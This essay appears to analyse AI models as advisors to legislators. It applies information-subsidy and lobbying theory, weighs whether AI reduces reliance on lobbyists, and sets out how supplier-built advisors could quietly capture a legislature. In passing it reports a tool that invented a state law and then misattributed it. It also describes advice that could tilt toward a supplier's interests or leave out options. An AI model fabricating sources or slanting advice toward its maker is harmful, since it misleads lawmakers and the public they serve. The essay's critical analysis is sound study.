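# AI advisors to legislators: information subsidy and the risk of quiet capture

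## How legislators get information, and what it means to subsidise it

AI advisors to legislators are language models that lawmakers and their aides use to research a subject, summarise documents, draft bills and speeches, compare options or recommend what to do. Lawmakers have long relied on their own staff, committee aides, public research agencies and lobbyists for this work. When the help comes from outside, free or below cost, political scientists call it a subsidy. AI systems now supply much of the same help. Private companies build most of these systems, and the legislatures that use them also write the laws those companies must obey.

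Some observers expect AI to free legislatures from lobbyists, because an office that can easily do its own research needs lobbyists' research less. Others fear quiet capture, in which a legislature's choices come to serve whoever supplies its advice, without any bribe, bargain or public dispute. Sceptics of both views expect AI advisors to sway few votes, since party, constituents and existing convictions decide most of them. Each view depends on how legislators get information now and how free help affects their decisions.

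A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage, then trains it further to follow instructions and answer questions. When an aide asks for a summary of a bill, the model builds the answer piece by piece, using patterns from its training and any documents that the aide or the software has supplied. It usually also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's question and usually hidden from the user. The supplier, meaning the company or public body that trains the model or runs it for the legislature, might use the system prompt to set a tone, restrict answers to official documents or rule out certain subjects. Two offices can get different answers to the same question from the same model because their system prompts differ.

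### One bill in a House office

Suppose ambulance services are closing in a rural district, and its member of the US House of Representatives wants a federal grant programme to keep them open. Her own staff will probably hear of the problem first. The Congressional Research Service (2025) analysed 1,377 job advertisements for posts in members' personal offices and found that offices expect caseworkers, who help constituents with federal agencies, to look out for local problems that legislation might fix.

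The bill would fall to a legislative assistant. The 144 advertisements for that post describe an aide who handles between one and nine issues, drafts bills and amendments, writes memos, floor statements and constituent mail, and meets advocacy groups. Offices typically ask for no more than two years of relevant experience in Congress. The advertisements reflect what offices hope for, and practice varies, but the job is clearly broad, and the aide handling the ambulance bill may also cover taxes, farming and veterans.

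Above the assistant, a legislative director runs the policy team and a chief of staff advises the member on her priorities. Before they commit anyone's time to a bill, they have practical questions to settle. The Congressional Research Service lists the common ones: which committee will receive the bill, whether it will attract cosponsors and support from both parties, when to introduce it, how it would affect the budget, and whether the Senate should have a companion measure. Staff time is short because office budgets are limited. The House spending bill for fiscal 2027 provides $900 million for members' basic office budgets, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, which works out at about $2 million per member for staff, rent, travel and other costs.

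The House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers draft for all members, usually turns the idea into legal text. By law, the office must be impartial on policy and treat its dealings with members as a lawyer treats dealings with a client (Congressional Research Service, *Office of Legislative Counsel*, 2014). But no House rule requires members to use it. Its lawyers also advise on drafts that other people have written (Congressional Research Service, 2004), so an association of ambulance operators could give the legislative assistant a finished text to work from.

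The drafting office is short of time. Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, told a House subcommittee that his office had prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments during the 118th Congress (2023–2024). Members introduced 10,564 bills in that Congress, so the office drafted nearly three for each one introduced. It had 73 attorneys in April 2025, and 56 per cent of them had served for less than ten years. To reduce its backlog, the office opened a "formatting only" track, in which it formats text that staff provide but does not review it for legal problems. That text could come from an aide, a lobbyist or a language model.

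After the member introduces the bill, it goes to a committee, whose aides usually know the subject better than hers do. According to *Congressional Staff* (Pontius and Bullock, 2003), committee aides work on hearings, markups (the meetings at which a committee amends a bill) and reports, and help on the floor and in negotiations with the Senate. They shape much of what members hear, because they propose witnesses and write the briefing papers. Congress also has its own research agencies. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions about policy and law, the Congressional Budget Office estimates what the grants would cost, and the Government Accountability Office examines how existing programmes perform.

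If the committee approves the bill, the majority party's leaders largely decide whether and when the House debates it. Party whips count votes and tell members how the party wants them to vote. Many members will rely on those cues because they cannot study every text. The annual defence bill for 2025 was 1,008 pages long when it left committee, by Burke's account. Members then proposed more than 1,387 amendments, and the version the House passed ran to 1,484 pages.

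Lobbyists can work at each of these stages. They could give the legislative assistant figures on closures, offer the committee a witness, and tell the bill's supporters which members are wavering.

### Agenda setting, framing and Gandy's idea

Help of this kind can affect what a legislature does long before a vote. Agenda setting is influence over which problems and options people consider at all. If the ambulance operators bring the member a report on closures in the week she picks her priorities, and nobody brings one on the district's failing water mains, she may pursue a bill only on the ambulances, though she would have cared about both. The term comes from research on mass media. Montgomery College's *Agenda Setting Theory* explains that, according to the theorists, the news media influence which problems the public and governments attend to by how much attention they give each.

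Framing is influence over how people describe a problem or an option, and so over which considerations seem to matter. A memo could present the grants as emergency care for patients who live an hour from a hospital, or as public money for private ambulance companies. Both descriptions may be accurate, but a member who reads only the first will weigh the bill differently from one who reads only the second.

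An information subsidy is information or policy work that someone with an interest in a decision gives to the decision-maker free or below cost. The communication scholar Oscar Gandy developed the concept in *Beyond Agenda Setting* (1982), where he asked who pays for the material that shapes agendas and described how corporations, bureaucrats, politicians and consumer advocates use the media and other channels to influence public policy. Finding, checking and summarising facts takes time and money, so a busy person who receives some facts ready-made will tend to use those and leave others undiscovered. The giver can therefore influence a decision without lying, by making some true facts easier to obtain than others.

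Gandy took the phrase from Randall Bartlett, an economist whose work he read as a postdoctoral researcher in the 1970s. In *Oral History of Oscar H. Gandy, Jr* (Pooley, 2024), he recalled being excited to find an economist who wrote about power and described information subsidies as a way of exercising it. Gandy was concerned about inequality, because organisations that already have influence can afford to give information away and so gain more influence over government decisions. Other researchers mostly applied the concept to newsrooms, where ready-made material from companies and agencies saves reporters work. More than thirty years after the book, Gandy (2016) wrote in *Toward a Political Economy of Framing* that scholars had applied the concept mainly to the media's agenda and to individual persuasion, and had done far less on legislatures, regulators and courts.

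### Lobbying as a legislative subsidy

The best-known account of subsidies to legislators is *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff. They developed their account by studying lobbying and did not cite Gandy. They began with two established theories that they thought explained too little.

Exchange theory treats lobbying as a trade, typically of campaign contributions for votes. Its weak point is enforcement, since each party can take what it wants and then break the bargain, and no neutral body will hold them to it. Persuasion theory treats lobbying as a strategic supply of information. *Information and Influence* (Austen-Smith, 1992), for example, models an interest group that can buy information about a policy and has access to legislators both when a committee decides what to propose and when members vote on it.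 The weak point of persuasion theory is honesty, since a lobbyist who wants to change a legislator's mind has a reason to mislead her. In both theories, the lobbyist is trying to change which policy a legislator supports.

Several long-standing observations are hard to reconcile with that aim. Lobbyists concentrate on legislators who already agree with them, avoid their opponents and approach the undecided infrequently. Political action committees (PACs), through which American interest groups give money to campaigns, also favour their allies. Their median contribution was well under $1,000, far below the legal ceiling. Hall and Deardorff cite research on two farm bills which found that agricultural PACs had won votes by giving only $180 more during the debate in 1985 and $130 more in 1990. They remark that legislators were practically giving their votes away at those prices. Public interest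 groups with no money to offer and few members to mobilise still get meetings, and legislators' offices often seek them out. Lobbyists also produce long reports and detailed analyses, although a member who only needs to decide between yes and no can get plenty of simpler cues from colleagues, party whips and constituents.

Hall and Deardorff's alternative rests on five assumptions. Legislators who want to influence policy must work at it, by writing bills, proposing amendments, negotiating and building coalitions. They and their staff have too little time, labour and information to do everything they want. They want to influence more than one policy in any period. They care about some policies more than others. Lobbyists are specialists, with more time and expertise on their few issues than a legislator can have.

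On these assumptions, a lobbyist can get more done by helping legislators who already share the lobbyist's objective than by trying to persuade those who don't. Hall and Deardorff call this help a legislative subsidy. It consists of policy information, political intelligence (such as a count of likely votes) and labour. They quote a senator from an older study who said that lobbyists could tell him "in thirty minutes or less what it would take me hours to learn".

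Their formal model is the one economists use for a household with a fixed income. A legislator divides her effort between the lobbyist's issue, on which she makes progress A, and all other issues, on which she makes progress O. Her satisfaction is

U = (O^ρ + (wA)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where w is the weight she puts on the lobbyist's issue and ρ, which is less than 1, reflects how willingly she accepts progress on one in place of progress on the other. Her budget line, the limit on what she can do, is

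O + pA ≤ I

where I is the total effort available and p is the price of progress on the lobbyist's issue, measured in progress forgone elsewhere. A lobbyist who helps unconditionally, with what Hall and Deardorff call a simple grant, raises I. A lobbyist who offers a matching grant, with more help the more work the office puts in, lowers p. Neither grant touches w or ρ. That is the precise sense of their claim that lobbying moves the legislator's budget line and leaves her preferences alone. Persuading her to care more about the issue would mean raising w.

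In a hypothetical example, an office has 100 hours to write bills and values two goals equally. Each bill takes 10 hours, so the office writes five bills on each goal. A lobbyist who cares about the first goal then supplies research and draft text that cut the time for a bill on that goal to five hours. If the office still spends 50 hours on each goal, it writes ten bills on the first and five on the second. Its preferences have not changed, but someone who saw only the bills might think it had come to care twice as much about the first goal.

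Halving the office time needed for progress on the first goal is equivalent to matching the office's work hour for hour, so the lobbyist has put in 50 hours. The form of the help matters a good deal, because if the lobbyist had instead handed over 50 hours of finished work on the first goal, the office could have moved some of its own time to the second and kept the two in balance. The table shows these cases and two variations, all for an office that starts with 100 hours and values the goals equally.

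| Outside help | Hours of help | Office's own hours (first / second goal) | Bills (first / second goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 / 50 | 5 / 5 |
| Simple grant for the first goal | 50 | 25 / 75 | 7.5 / 7.5 |
| Matching grant, office keeps its hours even | 50 | 50 / 50 | 10 / 5 |
| Matching grant, office readily swaps one goal for the other | 67 | 67 / 33 | 13.3 / 3.3 |
| Matching grant for both goals | 100 | 50 / 50 | 10 / 10 |

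Hall and Deardorff think the matching grant is more realistic. An aide who accepts a lobbyist's idea for an amendment must still develop the details, write the speech and find support among colleagues, and has to drop other work to do so. When an office readily swaps one goal for another, its work on the neglected goal falls, from five bills to about three in the table. The last row is relevant to AI advisors, which can work on almost any subject. Help that reduces the effort needed for every goal by the same proportion doesn't change the balance between them. The balance shifts when help is cheaper, or better, for some goals than for others.

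This account predicts the patterns that were once puzzling. Lobbyists should favour allies, above all their strongest ones, because a legislator who already gives an issue most of her time will put most of any extra time into it too. By the same arithmetic, a simple grant of 50 hours adds 25 hours of work on the first goal in an office that values the two goals equally, and 40 hours in an office that would spend 80 of its own 100 hours on that goal. Committee chairs and party leaders are especially good targets, because their control of the agenda lets them make more progress with each hour. Groups without money should gain access if their research is useful. Opposing lobbyists should seldom meet in the same office, because each side visits its own allies.

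Hall and Deardorff conclude that "representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised." A subsidy lets legislators do more for constituents whose cause they already support, but some groups can afford far more lobbying than others, and business interests predominate in Washington. Like a matching grant, the subsidy draws staff time to these groups' issues and away from whatever stood lower on the office's list, and neither the member nor the aide may ever know what was displaced. No one has taken a bribe or changed sides, so there is no ethics violation to find. Older theories of capture, in which an industry bends a public body to its own interests, usually involve a more visible bargain.

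### When lobbying changes minds

Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try directly to change a legislator's position when the legislator seems to have only a weak preference, a public vote is likely to settle the matter, and the result of that vote is in doubt. The competition for the last few votes on a famous bill is one example. They think this combination is fairly uncommon, because most legislators have firm positions on most issues and much of the work on a bill happens in committee or behind the scenes.

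Pressure from voters can also shift legislators' preferences. A grass-roots campaign that alerts parents to the effects of air pollution on asthmatic children might win over a legislator near the middle. It would push a committed supporter of clean air to work harder and a committed opponent to keep quieter, without changing either one's vote. Lobbyists may also change minds indirectly, by telling a friendly legislator which colleagues are wavering and why, so that she can persuade them. A study that only compares legislators' votes with their own contacts with lobbyists would miss that influence.

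Hall and Deardorff discuss framing only in a footnote to the article. They call it a promising way to understand persuasion, but object that no one had explained why a lobbyist's frame would hold when opponents can offer a different one. The objection is weaker where opponents never see the frame, as with a private memo or an answer on an aide's screen.

Later models complicate the picture of lobbyists choosing friendly legislators and helping them. *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (Ellis and Groll, 2019) models both sides as strategic and finds that policymakers can induce subsidies as well as receive them. A shortage of resources can even give a policymaker an advantage. *Persuasive Lobbying and the Value of Connections* (Awad and Minaudier, 2025) models persuasion instead, and shows that access to a like-minded policymaker is not necessarily worth more to an interest group, particularly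 when that policymaker is powerful. The value of access depends on the views and procedural powers of all the policymakers together. These results are theoretical and do not dispute that lobbyists tend to lobby their allies, but they make it unsafe to infer a lobbyist's influence from a single friendship.

Hall and Deardorff's milder view of lobbying also depends on legislators knowing what lobbyists want. They argue that an office can usually learn a group's aims from its testimony, reports and press releases, and that a lobbyist who lies soon loses access. A legislator can then accept help from people who share her aim and expect them to give her their best information. If she cannot tell what her helpers want, she cannot expect this, and their free advice may change her mind as well as save her time.

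## The case that AI makes legislatures less dependent on lobbyists

If legislators accept lobbyists' help because their offices are short of time, labour and information, an office with its own cheap AI assistant should need less of that help. The POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff to use AI, makes this argument, as do the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who wrote *Rewiring Democracy* (2025). In *Democracy 2.0*, a summary of the book, Schneier and Sanders write that legislators with few staff have historically looked to lobbyists and interest groups for help with bills, but that "increasingly, it's just as easy for them to use an AI tool."

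The argument is that lobbyists filled the gap when legislatures cut their staff or never had much, and that a cheap general AI assistant now lets a member research a subject, or check a lobbyist's claim or draft, without asking another lobbyist. Political scientists have long studied the loss of staff and how lobbyists make up for it, but the evidence that AI reduces this dependence comes mostly from legislators' own accounts.

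### Thin staffs and borrowed bills

*The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (Noveck, 2025), testimony by New Jersey's chief AI strategist, reports that committee staffs in Congress are about 40 per cent smaller than in 1980, and that the in-house expertise of Congress's research agencies has shrunk by 45 per cent since the mid-1970s. Americans send Congress more than 81 million messages a year.

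Congress hired many committee aides in the 1970s and cut their number after Republicans won control in 1994. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) reports that the cuts were especially deep at Ways and Means, the House committee that writes tax law. Under the committee's older method, members first agreed on what a tax bill should do. Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, then questioned staff about consequences and alternatives before writing any legal text. In the mid-1990s the committee began to demand legal text before markup, and over time more proposals came from outside groups.

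Voters have not objected to the cuts. In 2015 the political scientists Anthony Madonna and Ian Ostrander reported in Good Authority that a third of nearly 1,000 people surveyed had no opinion on whether Congress had too many staff, and that 92 per cent of the rest thought it did. Members had also moved aides from Washington to district offices, where they help constituents and do less work on policy. AI is attractive in these conditions because it could add capacity without adding staff.

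The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* reports that the House's drafting office has 59 per cent more attorneys than it had in the 2019–2020 Congress, but that their average experience has fallen by 22 per cent.

Many state legislatures have little staff to lose. About 60 people help South Dakota's lawmakers with research and drafting, the smallest legislative staff in the country, according to The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026). The members sit for up to 40 days a year and typically have other jobs. In Vermont, legislators have neither offices nor paid staff, as Monique Priestley, a Democratic member of the state House, told McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*

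Lobbyists and interest groups offer such legislators finished text. Political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2014) studied model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that brings companies together with conservative state legislators, and found that legislators relied on these bills more when they had little capacity to develop policy themselves. Joshua Jansa, Eric Hansen and Virginia Gray (2019) compared the texts of state laws and found that legislatures with less staff, pay and time copied more from other states. In *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) cite such research in arguing that a part-time legislator with little staff must find help somewhere, and that lobbyists provide it for free.

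These findings fit the argument, but a legislator can copy another state's law without depending on a lobbyist, and may do so because the law works. Legislatures with more staff also borrow language. Madonna and Ostrander mention a defence contractor's lobbyist who claimed that a congressional bill on weapons buying contained "word-for-word adaptations" of his side's language.

### What a cheap assistant changes

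A lobbyist knows a few subjects well. Sanders and Schneier expect AI to help legislators because it covers many more, and can draft provisions on crop-harvesting machinery as readily as on the efficiency of street lights. They think a single tool could do as much for an office as several extra staff, at far lower cost.

*Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern* (Hult, 2026) gives one example. Colleagues on a South Dakota committee asked Senator Amber Hulse to find out which states require people to contact the authorities when someone threatens suicide. She had two days, and she used AI summaries to decide which laws to read. The bill's sponsor then used her research to write amendments. Interest groups that work in many states can give legislators this kind of survey, so a member who can produce her own has one less reason to call them. In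 Kansas, the Republican representative Nick Hoheisel told The Economist that research that once took him hours now takes minutes.

Priestley uses AI to check lobbyists' statements while they testify, and told The Economist that she had "caught lobbyists in lies". If many members did the same, lobbyists would have more reason to be careful, because those caught lying soon lose access. These checks are less useful against a lobbyist who tells the truth selectively. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said that legislators need a broker who helps them understand "what they're not being told". A member can ask a model what a memo leaves out, but she has to think to do so.

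The checks can also be wrong. John McCullough, who heads South Dakota's legislative research council, asked an AI tool about an obscure point of procedure, and it cited a state law that does not exist. When he objected, the tool attributed the law to North Dakota, where it doesn't exist either. Kent Roe, a South Dakota representative, told Hult that he guards against such errors by asking the model a question ten times and trusting an answer that comes back nine times. That method catches random errors but will miss a mistake that the model makes consistently.

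Another of Priestley's bills shows that AI can change which outsiders a legislator relies on without ending that reliance. She used a model to compare how states protect the data they hold, and it pointed her to California's Information Practices Act. She then asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, whether it had worked on such laws, and introduced a Vermont bill that follows California's. She still consulted an advocacy group, but she chose the subject first and approached the group herself.

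How far AI can replace lobbyists depends on which parts of their help it can supply. The office in the earlier example has 100 hours, values two goals equally and needs ten hours for each bill. Suppose five of the ten hours go on research and drafting, and five on negotiating, finding cosponsors and counting votes. If a lobbyist does the research and drafting for the first goal, the office can write ten bills on it and five on the second. If an AI advisor does that work for both goals, the office can write ten bills on each, and the lobbyist's drafts no longer save it any time. But the lobbyist can switch to other help. Suppose he halves the remaining five hours for each bill on the first goal by telling the office which members are wavering and talking to them himself. The office could then write 20 bills on the first goal and ten on the second. It would be more productive than before, but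 it would still write twice as many bills on the lobbyist's goal as on the other.

Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, makes a more modest case. He told McQue that a model gives legislators a "leg up" in getting from a blank page to a first draft. In NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026), he adds that AI could reduce mistakes and human prejudice in lawmaking, since people also have biases and limitations. The comparison with people matters because members sometimes adopt a lobbyist's text almost unchanged. Coglianese does not think models can supply the judgement that makes a law effective and fair, and he worries that legislators who rely on them too much will stop thinking problems through.

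On Aubrey Wilson's account, AI makes a legislature more independent only if its own people know how to judge and replace the tools. Wilson, of the POPVOX Foundation, told a House subcommittee in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) that Congress cannot write AI laws and oversee agencies that use AI "from a position of institutional dependency". She asked for $1 million to set up an independent, nonpartisan office that would train members and staff. Microsoft, which sells the House its Copilot assistant, had begun delivering the existing training the month before. Wilson also asked for $650,000 for eight support agencies to test AI tools, with each agency comparing at least two products to avoid being tied to a supplier too early.

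Some legislators use AI because their leaders leave them little time. The Kansas House voted on 113 bills in two days in February 2026, according to Kansas News Service's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026). Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, a Democratic member who reads testimony herself, pointed out that the legislature already employs staff to summarise bills and find data. If a member uses a chatbot for work those staff would have done, lobbyists lose no influence.

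### Lobbyists have the same tools

The main objection is that lobbyists can use AI too, and that they have more money and more reason to produce text. The Brennan Center's *Congress Must Keep Pace with AI* (2024), which the POPVOX founder Marci Harris co-wrote, quotes an advertisement for software that finds every part of the annual defence bill relevant to a lobbyist's clients in seconds and emails a dozen congressional aides. Many aides were still searching the bill by keyword at the time. Harris and her co-authors thought that AI could widen this gap or help close it, depending on how quickly Congress adopted the tools.

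In early 2023 Nay, a researcher at Stanford, ran one of the first tests of a model as a lobbyist. Nay gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, the title and summary of a bill in Congress and a company's description of its business. The model had to decide whether the bill was relevant to the company, explain why and state its confidence. If it answered yes, it wrote to the bill's sponsor asking for changes. Across 485 pairings of bills and companies, it was right 75.1 per cent of the time. Answering no every time would have scored 70.9 per cent, so the model's answers added little useful information. The previous version scored only 52.2 per cent. In a sample letter for the drug company Alkermes, the model supported a bill that would let Medicare negotiate drug prices, which a human lobbyist for the company would probably have opposed.

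In March 2023, Sanders and Schneier were also worried about lobbyists. Their article *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, on Schneier on Security, described how a developer could train a model on past bills and their amendments to draft new ones. The Washington Times (2023) reported that they feared a flood of "microlegislation", small changes to large bills that legislators would hardly notice but that would be worth a great deal to a lobbyist's client.

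Models have improved greatly since, and lobbyists now use them for ordinary work. Gongwer, an Ohio statehouse news service, advises lobbyists to use AI to draft testimony and amendments, and to warn clients about bills before the clients ask. In Washington, congressional staff and outside groups send AI-written bills to the House's drafting office. One adviser to the office said its lawyers spend more time fixing these drafts than they would spend writing the bills from scratch. In March 2026 Burke told Congress that he was "bracing for AI to expand our workload", and that text from outside, whether written by a person or a computer, often takes significantly longer to revise.

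The scale of the problem is less clear. Requests to the office rose by 5.7 per cent, to 23,239, over the first 13 months of the current Congress, according to The Next Web. The 72 per cent rise cited in press reports covers only the first 60 days. Burke's figures do not separate AI-written drafts from others, or lobbyists' drafts from those of members' staff.

Even a modest increase in drafts could weaken the capacity argument, because the impartial lawyers who check bills help protect a legislature from lobbyists. When those lawyers fall behind, legislators are more tempted to use finished text from outside. Priestley told McQue that policy staff in Vermont worry about lobbyists handing AI-written amendments to a committee chair, who might use them without a lawyer's review. She knew of no case where this had happened.

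Those who expect AI to reduce lobbyists' advantage argue that cheap help benefits the side with fewer resources more. Nay suggested that AI would make lobbying more affordable, especially for nonprofits and individuals. *Bots in Congress* (Schuman, Harris and Graves, 2023) quotes Schneier and Sanders's hope that widely available AI could give "lobbying power to the powerless", though the two had also predicted that it would probably strengthen those who were already influential. Two former congressional technology fellows have since built a free advocacy platform, which the Congressional Data Coalition's *MyCapitol.ai, a digital advocacy platform* presents as a way to help groups with few resources.

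Whether the reply holds depends on how AI increases each side's output. Suppose an industry can produce 20 good briefings on a housing bill and a tenants' group can produce one. If AI lets each side produce ten times as many, the industry will have 200 and the tenants' group ten, so the industry will still produce 20 times as many. If AI instead lets each side produce 20 more, the totals will be 40 and 21, and the industry will produce less than twice as many. The second outcome is plausible for work with a natural limit. A trade association that has already read the whole defence bill gains little from reading it faster, but AI may let a small charity read it for the first time.

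Money still buys influence that AI-written text cannot provide. Nay conceded that campaign donations are arguably more influential than any letter. In Bloomberg Government's *Lobbyists Flirt with AI While Remaining Cautious of its Promises*, one lobbyist said that nothing could replace walking into a room and reading the audience within 30 seconds. If AI makes good briefings plentiful, meetings with members become scarcer by comparison, and established lobbyists are better placed to get those meetings.

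### How to tell whether dependence had fallen

Copied text is a better measure of how much legislators depend on lobbyists than how often they use AI, since a member can use a chatbot every day and still introduce the bill that a trade association gave her. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, and CNTR, a Brown University research centre, used computational methods to study how 1,804 state and federal bills on AI borrow language from one another (ACLU and CNTR, 2026). Researchers could use similar methods to compare new bills with lobbyists' model bills, before and after legislators started using AI. If the capacity argument is right, copying should fall most in the legislatures with the fewest staff.

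They would need to compare what the bills do as well as their wording. A legislator can ask a model to rewrite a lobbyist's bill, which hides the copying but keeps the policy. Models could also make bills share more text without any lobbyist's involvement, because they learn from existing laws and tend to reproduce them.

According to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), House offices have been able to sign up for Copilot since January 2026. Researchers could also compare how often offices with and without it ask lobbyists for research, and how much they change the drafts that lobbyists send. But offices chose whether to sign up, and those most eager to do so may already have been the least dependent on lobbyists. If the House assigned access to its next tool by lottery, researchers could separate the tool's effect from the habits of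 the offices that wanted it.

The subjects that offices choose to work on may be the best measure of whether AI has made them less dependent on lobbyists. Since lobbyists draw an office's time away from goals that no lobbyist helps with, an AI advisor that made every subject equally easy to work on should lead to more bills, hearings and amendments on problems that have no organised lobby. If offices only produced more on the subjects that lobbyists already favour, they would be faster but no more independent.

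## The case that AI advice could capture a legislature quietly

When a legislative office turns to an AI advisor instead of lobbyists for research, the advisor's supplier takes over part of the lobbyists' role and may have its own interests in the resulting laws. People who fear quiet capture think this could influence a legislature's choices more than lobbying does, with less chance of anyone noticing. They draw on a long literature about how industries come to control their regulators.

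### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry wants things that only the state can provide, such as limits on new competitors or control of prices. In one of his examples, trucks were taking freight from the railways by the early 1930s, and every American state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but half as much if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler found looser limits in states where farms had more trucks, roads were better, and railways mostly carried goods over long distances, where trucks competed weakly.

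Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, though scholars came to identify the article with the idea. Stigler thought researchers could infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject that method because almost any rule benefits somebody. By their definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The definition covers laws as well as agency decisions.

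Carpenter and Moss say that to show capture, a researcher must describe what the public interest required in terms that others could prove wrong, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry. The researcher must also show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Much of the literature fails to show intent. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would increasingly take the railways' view as it grew older. Scholars have often cited the letter as evidence that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only that one interested observer expected the railways to capture it.

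They also distinguish weak capture, in which an industry reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off with it, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off if the state abolished the regulation or replaced it entirely. Capture is corrosive when firms get rules or enforcement weakened. A company that sells AI advisors and wants lighter rules for AI would presumably aim for corrosive capture.

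Quiet capture is a broader idea than Carpenter and Moss's, since it includes cases where a legislature's choices come to serve its supplier without the supplier intending it. For example, a model's advice might favour its maker's interests because of the text the model was trained on. This would not meet their test for capture, but the resulting laws could be just as bad.

### Shared outlooks and unwatched issues

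Two later theories explain how an industry can get its way without buying officials' support. The law professor James Kwak studied American bank regulators, who adopted many of the banks' positions in the two decades before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. His *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) argues that officials are more likely to accept a view from people who they see as part of their own group, who have high status, or whom they know socially. In experiments he cites, players with high status got better deals even when everyone could see that the experimenters had assigned status at random. Banks had these advantages over consumer groups, and they could meet regulators again and again. In early 2011 the head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission estimated that more than 90 per cent of 475 recent meetings were with large institutions or corporations.

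Kwak expects such influence to matter most when an issue is complex and an agency has little capacity to study it. Legislators' offices often meet both conditions. A language model has no personal ties to a member's staff, but its technical prestige could make an aide readier to accept an answer she cannot check, as bankers' prestige did with regulators.

This kind of influence is very hard to prove, because officials can always give respectable reasons for what they believe. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak wrote that he would "completely concede the identification problem". Any regulatory decision has more than enough causes to explain it, and nobody collects data on which regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

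In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper examines the rules on hostile takeovers, which matter a great deal to managers and workers but seldom interest voters. He found that managers largely made those rules themselves, and that their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference mattered more than campaign donations. In the closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, he concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." Salience means how much an issue matters to the average voter compared with other issues.

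News coverage is the main corrective in Culpepper's account, because politicians respond to voters when they think voters are paying attention. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), he adds that business influence of this kind depends on deference to expertise, which populist parties have attacked. Legislators could find it easier to defer to a chatbot because it doesn't look like a business lobby. Research summarised by FAOS (2021), an employment research centre at the University of Copenhagen, finds that an issue's salience can change and that businesses try to keep issues quiet in various ways.

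Reporters have little chance of covering advice they cannot see. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes the nonprofit's attempt to find out what German ministers ask chatbots. The digital ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used them in that role. Yet he had told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often used them, particularly Claude, for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. In Britain, New Scientist obtained seven questions the technology secretary had asked ChatGPT, but the government rejected requests for broader lists as "vexatious".

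### Lessig's drift

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig takes a darker view of lobbying as a subsidy than Hall and Deardorff do. According to Yglesias's summary, quoted in *A model of political corruption*, Lessig argues that legislators who depend on lobbyists' help spend more and more of their time on the parts of their agenda that moneyed interests also support, even though nobody has bribed them.

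Lessig imagines a member of Congress who campaigned on stopping internet piracy and on helping working mothers on welfare. On her first day she finds a line of lobbyists eager to help with piracy and none to help with welfare. After two years she can truthfully say she supported only causes she believed in, but the help available determined how much she did for each.

Hall and Deardorff had already recognised this effect. Lessig adds that the prospect of help and campaign money can also shape a legislator's positions. On an obscure subject, a member with no firm view may adopt one that will please a potential donor. Nobody will see her change sides, because she never took the other side in public. This part of his argument applies less well to AI, since members have little reason to please a chatbot, which cannot donate to them. The argument about drift in effort applies more directly, because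 it requires only that help be easier to get on some issues than on others.

### Cheaper help on some issues

An AI advisor could produce that drift while helping with every goal. The office in the earlier example has 100 hours, two equally valued goals and bills that take ten hours each. Suppose an AI advisor cuts the time per bill to four hours on the first goal but only to eight on the second. If the office keeps dividing its hours evenly, its output rises from five bills on each goal to 12.5 on the first and 6.25 on the second. If it readily trades one goal for the other, it will put about 67 hours into the first goal, enough for 16.7 bills, and 33 into the second, enough for 4.2. It then writes fewer bills on the second goal than it did without AI, even though the advisor made those bills quicker to write.

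AI advisors could help more with some subjects than others without anyone intending it. A model has more to draw on for subjects with a large published literature, and organised groups with research budgets write much of the literature on their own subjects. A statute on drug patents might therefore be easier to draft with a model than one on the upkeep of mobile-home parks. A supplier could also make the help uneven by improving the product for some uses or restricting it for others.

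Lobbyists mainly help their allies, but an AI advisor can change how much work an issue takes in every office that uses the advisor, including those of members indifferent to the issue. Even a small difference in workload could shift a good deal of a legislature's total effort.

### Options that nobody misses

Suppose an aide working on rural ambulance closures asks a model how Congress could keep the services open. The answer accurately describes grants, tax credits, shared county services and training for volunteers, but leaves out a rule that would make insurers pay more for emergency ambulance trips. The aide can check every statement and find no error, yet the legislator never hears about the insurance rule.

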